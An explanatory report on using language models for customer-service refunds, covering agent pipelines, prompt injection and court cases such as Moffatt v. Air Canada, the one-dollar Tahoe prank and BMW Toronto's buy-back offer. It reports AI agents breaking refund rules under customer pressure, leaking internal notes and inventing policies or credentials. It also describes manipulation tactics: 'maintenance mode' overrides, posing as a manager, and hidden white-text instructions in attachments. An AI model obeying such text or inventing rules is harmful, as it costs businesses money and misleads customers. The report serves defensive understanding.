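# Are large language models reliable enough for customer service? Errors, manipulation and refunds

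## How a language model handles a support request

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that responds to the text it receives with a reply or a request to another program. Many companies now use one in the chat window of their help pages to answer questions about deliveries and returns, change bookings and, in some cases, grant refunds. Staff used to do this work alone or with the help of a scripted menu. Companies like language models because they can respond to any sentence a customer types, not just choices that programmers wrote down. This also makes their behaviour harder to predict. Models sometimes misstate company rules to honest customers, and some customers get them to do unrelated work or grant discounts or refunds that the company does not owe.

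The term "support chatbot" covers two different products. One only answers customers' questions, using the company's help pages. The other, a support agent, can also look up the company's records and act on them, for example by cancelling an order. *A practical guide to building agents*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, makes the same distinction. It does not count a simple chatbot as an agent because the model does not control the steps of the work. OpenAI gives refund approval as a good job for an agent, since refunds involve exceptions and judgement that a fixed checklist handles badly.

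The distinction matters because the two kinds of mistake have different remedies. If a bot that can only answer questions writes "your refund is on its way", no money moves. The company can correct the false statement or, if the customer has already relied on it, make good on it. If a support agent that can issue refunds pays $80 to the wrong person, a correction in the chat does not bring the money back, and the company has to recover it or write it off. It is better to prevent these mistakes before payment by limiting what the agent can pay or checking each request.

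### One refund from start to finish

Suppose Dana bought headphones for $80 from an online shop. They arrived twelve days ago, and the left side has stopped working. The shop's policy (its written rules on what a customer may receive and what someone must check first) allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery, paid to the card Dana used.

*trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on the automatic grading of agents, sets out eight duties for a retail refund agent. The agent must establish who the customer is, look up the order, read the refund policy for that item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. It must refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate the case if the customer does not qualify. Every detail it passes to another program must come from the task or from something it has already looked up, and its closing reply may assert only what those lookups support. Most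 of these duties concern how the agent handles the request, not the outcome. An agent that pays Dana the right sum without checking her identity has still broken the rules, and next time it could pay someone posing as her.

Before Dana's first message, the company's software inserts a system prompt, which contains the company's instructions to the model. *Customer support agent*, a developer's guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, builds one for an invented car insurer. It contains an identity for the assistant, facts about the company and its products, sample conversations and a short list of prohibitions, including one against making promises the assistant has no authority to make. The shop's prompt would include its refund rules. If the shop cut its refund period to 14 days last week and nobody edited the prompt, the model will fluently state the old rule to everyone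 who asks, however capable it is.

Then Dana writes that one side is dead and she wants her money back. She gives no order number, and it is not quite clear whether she would accept a replacement. The model can misread what she wants or take her word for facts that can only be checked in the records, such as the delivery date.

Next, the model needs the relevant rules and the facts of the order. If the rules are too long for the system prompt, a search program finds the passages that best match the question and adds them to the model's input. Order details change by the hour, so the model gets them through a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes a structured request, with the name of the tool and the details to fill in. The company's code carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation.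 The model then makes further calls if necessary before it writes an answer. This process can fail in several ways. The search may return the policy for business customers, Dana may have two orders for headphones, or the database may time out and leave a gap that the model fills with a plausible date.

The model pays the refund the same way it looks up the order. It writes a request that names the refund tool, the order and $80, and other code moves the money. The request's format doesn't mark it as more serious than a lookup, which is why OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool by its financial impact and whether its actions can be reversed. The agent may skip the eligibility check, get the amount wrong or pay the wrong account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test of whether agents pay the wrong account. A scripted customer asks for a refund to a PayPal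 account that did not pay for the order. When told that policy forbids this, the customer calls it unacceptable, threatens to complain and resists a transfer to staff. Agents running on leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule even though it was in their system prompt. When ordinary code checked this rule before the return tool could run, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. This kind of external check, which tests a proposed action outside the model that talks to the customer, also works when the model has got the rule wrong.

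The last step where a model can make a mistake is the reply. It can announce a refund that failed, or promise the money in two days when the bank takes ten. It can also disclose too much, even if it planned a correct reply in the same turn. In one test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent handled a refund request for a headset from a customer whose profile carried internal warnings. In its planning text, the agent correctly decided to tell the customer that the case needed specialised review and to leave out the warnings. Its reply started that way but then listed the warnings, including a note about "concerns about past refund behavior".

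Small error rates add up over a sequence like this. If an agent got each of eight steps right 99% of the time, and errors were independent, about 92% of refunds would go through without an error. At 95% per step, about 66% would.

### Why a rule in the prompt is only an influence

A language model has less to go on than a human employee when distinguishing the company's refund policy from a customer's claims about it. Before the model produces anything, software joins the system prompt, Dana's messages, the retrieved documents and the results of tool calls into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Special markers show where each contribution begins and what role it has, but Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for programmers, points out that the chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". The model extends that sequence one token at a time,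 and everything already in it affects which token is likely to come next.

A rule such as "no refunds after 30 days" therefore makes a refusal more likely on day 45 but does not rule out a payment, and what the customer types also affects the odds. Ordinary code that rejects any refund request after day 30 does so whatever the customer types. OpenAI (2025) makes a similar point in its description of the text format for its gpt-oss models. A developer can describe the desired output layout in the prompt, but this only influences the model, and guaranteeing the layout requires enforcing it by other means while the model generates. The same limit applies to a refund rule in the prompt.

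Developers try to give the company's words more weight than the customer's. OpenAI ranks system and developer instructions above the user's, with the output of tools at the bottom, and trains its models to resolve conflicts in that order. But companies' instructions don't always go in the system field. The sample code in Anthropic's support guide puts only the assistant's identity there. The product facts, sample conversations and prohibitions go in a first message labelled as the user's, followed by a prewritten reply, "Understood". The rule against unauthorised promises therefore has the same label as a customer's request for one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that even when the labels differ, models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

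SQL injection is an older version of this problem. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this with queries that treat whatever is typed in the field as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent fix, because they predict the next token without separating data from instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer powers can trick into using its own.

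In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (August 2023), David C imagined an attack on a bank's assistant. While reading a customer's transactions to answer a question about monthly spending, the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a payment reference and sends the customer's money to the attacker. He advised treating these systems like beta software, which a company might not allow to make transactions for customers at all. Companies have since allowed this, and his later advice accepts that models will call tools. It focuses on fixed, non-model safeguards that limit what those calls can do.

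Training helps models follow rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that its models have broadly improved over time at following the company's published rules for model behaviour, which include a chain of command from OpenAI to the developer to the user. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the rules, partly because no training can cover every situation and partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, written for Anthropic's customers, Shazal and Koen (2026) warn that a rule in the prompt is "one injection or one bad sample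 away from being skipped". A bad sample is an unlucky draw of tokens, which can happen without an attacker.

### Honest errors and manipulation

An honest error is a wrong answer or action in a conversation where nobody tried to mislead the model. Suppose Tom asks whether he can return a jacket he bought in the sale. The policy allows 14 days for returning sale items, but the model's reply gives him 30, and the warehouse sends his parcel back on day 20. Private data can also leak by accident, which OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists as a risk separate from any attack.

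Prompt manipulation means wording a message so that the model departs from the company's instructions. The message doesn't have to look technical. Suppose Lena's headphones arrived 45 days ago, too late for a refund. She falsely claims that someone approved one by phone yesterday, and threatens to post about the shop everywhere if it doesn't honour that. The model apologises and refunds her. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares such an agent to a human support worker who can give refunds and will sometimes be swayed by false claims and threats. Employers plan for that by having other systems cap what any one worker can give away, and OpenAI recommends the same for agents.

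A direct prompt injection is text a user types that the model treats as an instruction overriding the company's. Lena could have tried one by typing that the assistant was now in maintenance mode, that the refund rules no longer applied and that it must return $80 to her card at once. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's standard example is a similar message in which the user announces a "debug mode" and demands the assistant's hidden rules.

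In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working. Omar asks politely for a refund on a camera and attaches a repair shop's report. The report includes an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI system reading it to record the fault as present on delivery and skip the date check. The model follows the hidden instruction and pays the refund. Omar may have added the text himself, or he may not know it is there. David C describes the same trick in recruitment, where a CV contains a hidden instruction for the screening model to approve the candidate.

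Sources define "prompt injection" differently, which affects how to read a supplier's assurances. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for text from a third party, other than the user or the AI. Lena's maintenance-mode message would not count under that definition, though it is an obvious concern for a shop. Shazal and Koen include injections from both users and third parties, and tell developers to test for each separately. A company told that its agent "resists prompt injection" should ask whether anyone tested it with customers who lie.

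Honest errors and manipulation also need to be measured separately. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does the right thing in ordinary use, as distinct from its average score. Robustness to manipulation is how well it follows its instructions when someone tries to make it break them. An honest error that affects one customer in a thousand will probably keep affecting about one in a thousand. But if one manipulation attempt in a thousand succeeds, the person who found the wording can use it again and tell others. David C expects most attackers to need several tries, so a log of failed tool calls may expose them early.

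### What companies expect

A company wants its support agent to state the policy correctly, take the action the policy calls for, give the same answer to the same case, make no concessions the company does not owe, and hand over to staff when a case needs it. Anthropic gives developers numerical targets, not measured results, for some of these. Price quotes and general facts about the company and its products should be right 100 percent of the time. The agent should recognise when a conversation needs a person at least 95 percent of the time, and typically settle 70 to 80 percent of inquiries without staff. If 2,000 conversations a month need a person, an agent that recognises 95 percent of them still misses 100.

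Of the expectations for an agent, consistency is the hardest to judge from an average success rate. An agent that handles nine in ten refund cases correctly might fail on the same difficult tenth every time, or it might fail occasionally on any of them. In the second case, Dana could get her refund on Monday and her neighbour, with the same headphones and the same fault, could be refused on Tuesday. Researchers can distinguish the two patterns by running each case many times and measuring how often all the runs succeed, a measure called pass^k.

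Whether language models are reliable enough for customer service is therefore too broad a question to answer without specifying the task, the model's authority and the consequences of an error. A wrong answer about opening hours wastes someone's trip, while a wrong refund loses the shop $80, or much more if other people hear about it. Limiting the model's authority can reduce the harm without changing the model. In the design that Shazal and Koen recommend, the model can only propose a refund, and a person or a fixed rule decides whether to pay it. A mistaken request for $80 then takes up a reviewer's time instead of losing the shop the money, provided the reviewer or the rule catches it.

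## Air Canada's chatbot and the refund rule it got wrong

In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer, Jake Moffatt, C$812.02 because the chatbot on the airline's website had misstated a refund rule. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and acted on the answer, so the error did not result from manipulation. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the exchange and the airline's defence.

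### What the chatbot told Moffatt

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the site's "Bereavement travel" page, where the airline said it did not accept requests after the trip.

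Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative said anything about applying afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38, then applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The representative said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay Moffatt.

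The decision does not establish that a language model made up the refund rule, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case that way. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, described it only as an automated system that responds to what a user types. The conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many support bots still chose from replies that staff had written in advance. An employee working from an outdated rule could have written the wrong answer, or a language model could have generated it. The case is therefore good evidence of what a company may owe for a wrong automated answer, but it does not show how often language models give one.

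### The tribunal's reasoning

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, did not name a legal basis for the claim, and Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that each of five things was more likely true than not: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, it made an untrue or misleading statement, it was negligent in making that statement, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this reliance caused a loss.

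The duty of care followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, that would also excuse the airline for what its staff tell passengers at the desk. Rivers took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". PYMNTS attributes this idea to the airline, but the wording is Rivers's paraphrase. He replied that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

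That the statement was untrue was hardly in dispute, since it contradicted the airline's own page and a representative had already conceded the point.

On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had given no information about how it built, tested or updated the bot, and argued only that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. A company with good testing records might be better able to show reasonable care, but Rivers did not say what such care would involve or how much testing would be enough.

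Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to believe the chatbot's answer, even though it linked to the page with the correct rule. A cautious customer might have clicked the link, but Rivers said the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if they had known they would have to pay full fare. He added taxes and charges to the $380 fares, bringing the two flights to $979.48, and subtracted that from the $1,630.36 he understood Moffatt had paid, which left damages of $650.88. (The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, so the award appears to be $10 short.) He also awarded $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt received roughly the discount the chatbot had described, although Rivers never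 held that its reply was a binding promise. Whether a seller must honour an offer that a customer has tricked a bot into making is a separate question.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not supply the relevant text. Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence.

This was a small case, decided by a tribunal that Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Rivers decided it on written submissions, without a hearing, and an employee represented the airline. Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but a small-claims tribunal's reasoning does not bind higher courts or courts elsewhere. The B.C. Supreme Court can also review the tribunal's decisions, and in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) it considered an application to review one about another airline.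 A better-prepared defendant that submitted its contract terms and testing records as evidence would give a court more to decide.

Lawyers elsewhere cite the case anyway, because few others have addressed so directly whether a company is responsible for a chatbot that misleads a customer. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) turned to it when they considered that question in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*.

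### Cursor's login policy

There is much less doubt about the technology in the case of Cursor, a code editor built around AI. In April 2025 some of its users found that the program logged them out whenever they switched computers. One wrote to support, and a bot called "Sam" replied by email, citing a policy that did not exist. eWeek quotes the bot's explanation that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

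The user posted the exchange online, and other programmers, many of whom work on several machines, took it as an official change. Cursor corrected it on Reddit three hours later, according to dev.ua. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations, whereas TNN Support's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, refers to complaints and threats to cancel. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised. He blamed an AI hallucination and a bug in how the software managed login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

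The customer had reported a real fault, and the bot explained it away. If the bot had said it did not know and passed the message to staff, Cursor would have received a useful bug report. The error was also harder for a customer to catch than Air Canada's. Moffatt could in principle have compared the chatbot's answer with the airline's page, but Cursor's users had no page to check because the policy did not exist.

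An invented policy differs from an ordinary factual error because it reaches customers through the company's own support channel, sounds like a real policy, and changes what they think they may do. PYMNTS calls this kind of gap-filling "confabulation" and reserves "hallucination" for false outputs such as made-up citations, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. Some invented policies will never come to light, because a customer who is told that a faulty kettle can't be refunded may throw it away instead of complaining. A company that counts complaints will therefore miss some of its chatbot's errors.

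### How a model arrives at a rule that does not exist

A language model writes what is likely to follow the text so far, so it can produce a rule that is in none of the company's documents. Suppose someone asks a software company's bot why they keep getting logged out, and neither the system prompt nor the help pages cover it. The model's training text contains many support replies to similar questions, and some of them mention device limits or security measures, so a similar explanation is a likely continuation. It sounds right because other companies have such rules, but choosing the next token doesn't involve checking whether this company does.

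A model can also generate "I don't know". But if its developer trains it on ratings of its answers, and raters prefer definite answers, it will generate "I don't know" less often. A company can counter this by instructing the model to pass the customer to a human agent whenever the documents don't answer the question. Like any instruction in a prompt, this makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

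Conflicting documents cause a different problem. Suppose the shop that sold Tom his sale jacket has a sale page that allows returns within 14 days, a general returns page that allows 30, and an old FAQ that allows 30 for everything. If Tom doesn't mention the sale, a search may find only the two pages with the 30-day limit. If it finds all three, the model may still follow the majority, or blend them into a rule that appears on none of them, such as 14 days for cash and 30 for store credit. A more capable model might notice the conflict and ask Tom whether the jacket was in the sale, but it still could not tell from the text alone which page the shop meant to keep.

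Retrieval, which means searching the company's documents for the relevant passage, reduces these errors. Given the correct passage, a model can restate the rule instead of generating one from general patterns. But the search can miss the passage, the passage can be out of date, or the documents may not cover the question.

A German case illustrates the last of these. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and offered appointments. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the two doctors who run the company, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it named aesthetic medicine, and in reply to a third question it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two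 titles do not exist. The judgment, available from the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, also records that the chatbot ended every answer by offering an appointment.

Aesthetify said its contractor had trained the bot only on the company's own website texts and frequently asked questions, stored in a vector database, which software can search by similarity of meaning. The other side did not accept this account, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claim about the two men's qualifications. The site had at some point advertised that other doctors at the company held specialist titles, and the model may have applied those titles to the two men, though the court did not investigate this. If the company's account is correct, the bot answered three plain questions falsely even though its reference material was accurate about the men's qualifications.

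After a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the bot off, added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and put a filter after the model to suppress that word in replies. The filter works even when the model doesn't follow the instruction, but it would presumably also stop the bot from using the word for a doctor who really is a specialist. For refund rules, a shop could display the relevant paragraph of its policy word for word instead of having the model restate it. The customer would then see the actual rule, provided the search had found the right one and the shop had kept it current.

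### What courts and regulators have decided since

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited Aesthetify from using the three titles for its directors, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The claim was for misleading advertising under German unfair competition law, so no customer had to show a loss and the court did not need to find negligence.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody at the company had decided on these answers. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on it, since it had the bot reprogrammed without difficulty after the complaint. The court compared the bot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's entries, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the operator's own commercial conduct. Aesthetify also argued that people know AI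 makes mistakes and check its answers. The judges found no basis for this. They thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the bot if its customers distrusted it.

The court added that, even if the company were liable only for carelessness, it should have foreseen questions about its doctors' qualifications and tested for them. This ruling is more specific than Rivers was about what care involves, which includes checking the questions customers are most likely to ask, especially where health is at stake. The court did not decide whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with leading questions.

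DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes Hamm and *Moffatt* as a possible trend towards strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for what chatbots tell customers on companies' own websites. That description fits Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where Rivers found negligence, though on little evidence. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the law firm CMS noted in June 2026 that the judgment was not yet final.

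A Chinese court reached the opposite result, on different facts. A user named Liang asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he showed it evidence of the error, the app promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court held that an AI cannot itself make a legally binding promise, that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf, and that Liang had to prove fault and actual harm. The false answer had not affected any decision he made. Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026 and describes it as final.

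Moffatt bought two flights because of what the chatbot told him, but the answer Liang received did not change what he did. The cases also differ because an airline writes its own refund rules and can check its chatbot against them, while the developer of a general-purpose app cannot check every fact about every university. The Hangzhou decision therefore offers little reassurance to a shop whose bot misstates its own returns policy.

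Other German rulings concern false statements about third parties. A Munich court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, and Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the ruling in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* According to ASIS International, the judges found that a disclaimer telling users to verify the answers was not enough, and Google said it would appeal. In October 2026, *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported that a court in Aachen had issued an interim injunction against false claims about a senior doctor in Google's AI mode. These are not customer service cases, but the Munich ruling is relevant to companies that plan to rely on a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window.

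DLA Piper found no comparable American decision as of June 2026. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act without waiting for a customer to sue. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another firm supplies it. One of its examples is an agent that handles refunds and sometimes overlooks the company's extended returns period. The CMA expects someone with suitable experience to review such conversations regularly, and the company to correct the prompts or workflow quickly. Since April 2025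 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court, as Pinsent Masons explains. For a large retailer, that is a far greater risk than an award like Moffatt's, especially as a bot can repeat one wrong rule to thousands of customers before anyone complains.

Insurers have begun to limit their coverage of generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. A bot that only picks from prewritten replies would seem to fall outside this definition, so the type of chatbot, which Air Canada did not specify, could matter in an insurance dispute. The exclusions apply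 to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, and which probably never covered a misquoted fare. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were filing more of these exclusions, but that it might not be clear how widely they would use them until policies came up for renewal.

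## The one-dollar car and chatbots that answer anything

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, got its chatbot to write computer code, suggest a rival's truck and agree to sell a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. Unlike Jake Moffatt, who believed what Air Canada's chatbot told him, these visitors knew the answers were wrong and had set out to get them. Their prank raised the question of whether a company must keep a promise that someone has tricked its bot into making. It also showed that people can use a support bot for a lot of unrelated work at the company's expense.

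### How the prank worked

Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at Chevrolet Bolts on a car dealership's website when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT", according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). He wondered how general the bot was, so he asked it for a script in the programming language Python, and it wrote one. He posted screenshots on the social network Mastodon, someone reposted them on X, and other people went to the site to see what they could get the bot to do.

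Chris Bakke got the dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar. According to The Decoder, he first asked the bot to agree with customers and gave it the wording of its reply, then made his bid. The bot answered that it was a deal and "a legally binding offer", as quoted in Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*. This was a direct prompt injection. Colin Fraser instead lied to the bot, posing as a manager at the dealership and telling it what to offer. It cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added extras, including a weekend at a resort.

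The bot could promise a car but had no way to deliver one. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, noticed unusual traffic on the site and shut the bot down there. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers were using Fullpath's chatbots, which it had started offering about six months earlier. He said the pranksters "were at it for hours" and failed far more often than they succeeded. Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the bot often rejected silly requests and insisted on talking about cars. That is a fair defence of the bot's average behaviour, but the pranksters could try as often as they liked and post only the successes. The trick did not work everywhere. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the attempt failed.

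A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a conductor in London, got the parcel company DPD's chatbot to insult DPD. He had started experimenting with it out of frustration when it could not help him with a delivery, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. Vissers's *Real-world attacks on LLM applications* lists both incidents as prompt injections, but Beauchamp, unlike Bakke, had come with a genuine request. Both incidents involved much weaker models than companies can buy today, so they are poor evidence of how a current support bot would behave.

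### Would the dealer have had to sell?

Business Insider and Futurism both say the one-dollar offer was not legally binding, without explaining why. No one appears to have taken it to court. The two publications are probably right, but for reasons that would not protect a dealer whose bot made a more believable mistake.

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. The California Supreme Court's *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), a case about another car dealer's wrong price, sets out the usual test for an offer. A statement is an offer if it justifies the other person in thinking that saying yes will conclude the deal. Courts consider how the statement would appear to a reasonable person in the customer's position, given all the circumstances, and the seller's private intentions ordinarily don't count. This test weakens a company's argument that it did not intend what its bot wrote. It weakens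 Bakke's case much more, because nobody reasonably thinks that a dealer is inviting the public to buy new SUVs for a dollar, and he had written the seller's reply himself.

The dealer could also argue that the bot had no authority to set prices. That argument may fail under a rule called apparent authority. A company can be bound by a representative who exceeded their instructions if the company's own conduct gave the customer good reason to think the representative had permission. If a shop puts someone behind the till, customers can assume that person is allowed to take money for goods, whatever the staff handbook says. A dealer does something similar when it puts a bot on its website under its own name and lets it discuss prices.

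Courts developed this rule for people, and how far it covers software is not settled. The Hangzhou court that rejected Liang's claim took the view that an AI cannot act as a company's agent or representative, as Gowling WLG explains. A court elsewhere could avoid the question by treating the bot's messages as the company's own, roughly as the tribunal did with Air Canada's website.

Even when a human employee makes the offer, apparent authority has limits that would defeat both pranksters. A customer can't rely on it for something no sales assistant would plausibly have permission to do, such as giving away a car. The appearance of authority also has to come from the company's conduct. Fraser's discount of about 7% was believable, but the bot offered it because he had pretended to be the manager. A customer who got the same quote without tricking the bot would have a far better claim to the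 Trax at $17,300.

Even when the customer is honest and the wrong price is believable, the seller may escape the sale by proving a mistake, as in *Donovan*. In April 1997 a newspaper printed an advertisement for a used 1995 Jaguar at $25,995. The dealer, Lexus of Westminster, had meant that price for a 1994 model, but the newspaper's staff had mixed up the two. Brian Donovan went to see the car, noticed rust and worn tyres, and offered to write a cheque for the advertised price. The sales manager refused and asked for $37,016. The dealer had $35,000 invested in the car and later sold it for $38,399.

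The California Supreme Court held that Donovan and the dealer had a contract. California makes it unlawful for a dealer to refuse to sell a car at its advertised price, so buyers can reasonably treat such an advertisement as an offer, and Donovan had accepted it. But the court let the dealer cancel the contract because the dealer had made the mistake in good faith and did not bear the risk of it, and because enforcing a price so far below the intended one would have been unconscionable (grossly unfair). Two judges dissented.

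A chatbot's error fits this reasoning only in part. A reply to one visitor may not count as an advertisement, in which case the California statute would not help the customer. But the newspaper caused the Jaguar error, while a dealer chooses its own chatbot and decides which prices it can see. A judge might well conclude that a company that lets a language model quote prices without checking them has accepted the risk that some will be wrong. The size of the error also matters, since a dealer is unlikely to persuade a court that a price 7% too low is unconscionable.

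### BMW Toronto's buy-back offer

In 2026 a Canadian dealer's chatbot made a mistake that these rules handle less easily. Zach Giacomelli was facing a large repair bill on his 2021 BMW X3 and asked BMW Toronto, where he had bought it used in 2023, whether it would buy the car back. The chatbot texted him under the name "Quinn", asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79. Giacomelli did not know it was a chatbot. According to Edelstein (2026), *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, which draws on reporting by CBC News, a salesperson then phoned to say that the offer was an error and that the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most.

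The sum was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, said that a human employee's miscommunication had led the bot to mistake the loan balance for the price the dealership would pay. It was an honest mistake that a more capable model might also have made if given the same mislabeled figure. A rule in ordinary code that compared each offer with the dealership's valuation would have caught it.

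Giacomelli would have had a much stronger case than Bakke. The price was high but believable, and an offer that clears the seller's loan is easy to take seriously. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* argues that Quinn was acting for the dealership and that customers could not tell whether Quinn was a person or a machine. One reader objected in the comments that a human in Quinn's job would have no authority to value a car either. Another replied that in a screenshot of the chat, Quinn said it would have the team review the car. If Giacomelli read that before he got the price, he had good reason to think somebody with authority had approved the offer.

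The weak point in his case was that he asked for C$28,000 instead of accepting the offer, and under ordinary contract rules a counter-offer rejects the original offer. Quinn reportedly answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested coming in at 3:30 that day to "lock in" the deal. A court could read that as accepting C$28,000 or as inviting him to finish negotiating in person. A lawyer CBC consulted thought it reasonable to believe there was an agreement, because the bot had arranged the meeting.

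The dealership could have pleaded mistake. The offer was about C$7,160, or 36%, more than it wanted to pay, an error at least as large in proportion as the one over the Jaguar. But the error came from its own employee and software, and the dealership found out before any money or paperwork had changed hands. An Ontario court would also apply Canadian law, under which *Donovan* is at most a useful comparison. If Giacomelli had already bought another car in reliance on the offer, he might also have had a claim for negligent misrepresentation, like Moffatt's.

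The case never reached a judge, so it set no precedent. The dealership reinstated the offer of C$27,162.79 after CBC got in touch, and Shadbolt said it wanted to "do right" by the customer. Unlike the far more famous one-dollar Tahoe offer, this believable one cost a dealer money. Similar disputes may end the same way when, as here, the sum is too small for a long court case and the story is embarrassing. The trade was still discussing the case in September, when Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) used it as a lesson for other dealerships.

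### Who pays for the Python script

Nobody would sue over White's request for code, but someone had to pay for the answer. Suppliers of language models usually charge the account holder for each token the model reads or writes. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plug-ins, ready-made programs that small businesses add to their websites, and found two payment arrangements. With some plug-ins, the website's owner has an account with the model supplier and pays for every reply. With others, the plug-in company pays the supplier and charges the owner a regular fee that depends on usage.

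CIO.com, a news site for technology managers, reported on the practice in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (April 2026). Its best evidence concerns Amazon's customer service bot. People had posted examples of the bot writing code for the Fibonacci sequence, a standard programming exercise, and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO.com reproduced this. The most widely shared example after Amazon's, an image that appeared to show a bot from the restaurant chain Chipotle writing code, is doubtful. Chipotle said that the image was fake and that its bot did not use generative AI.

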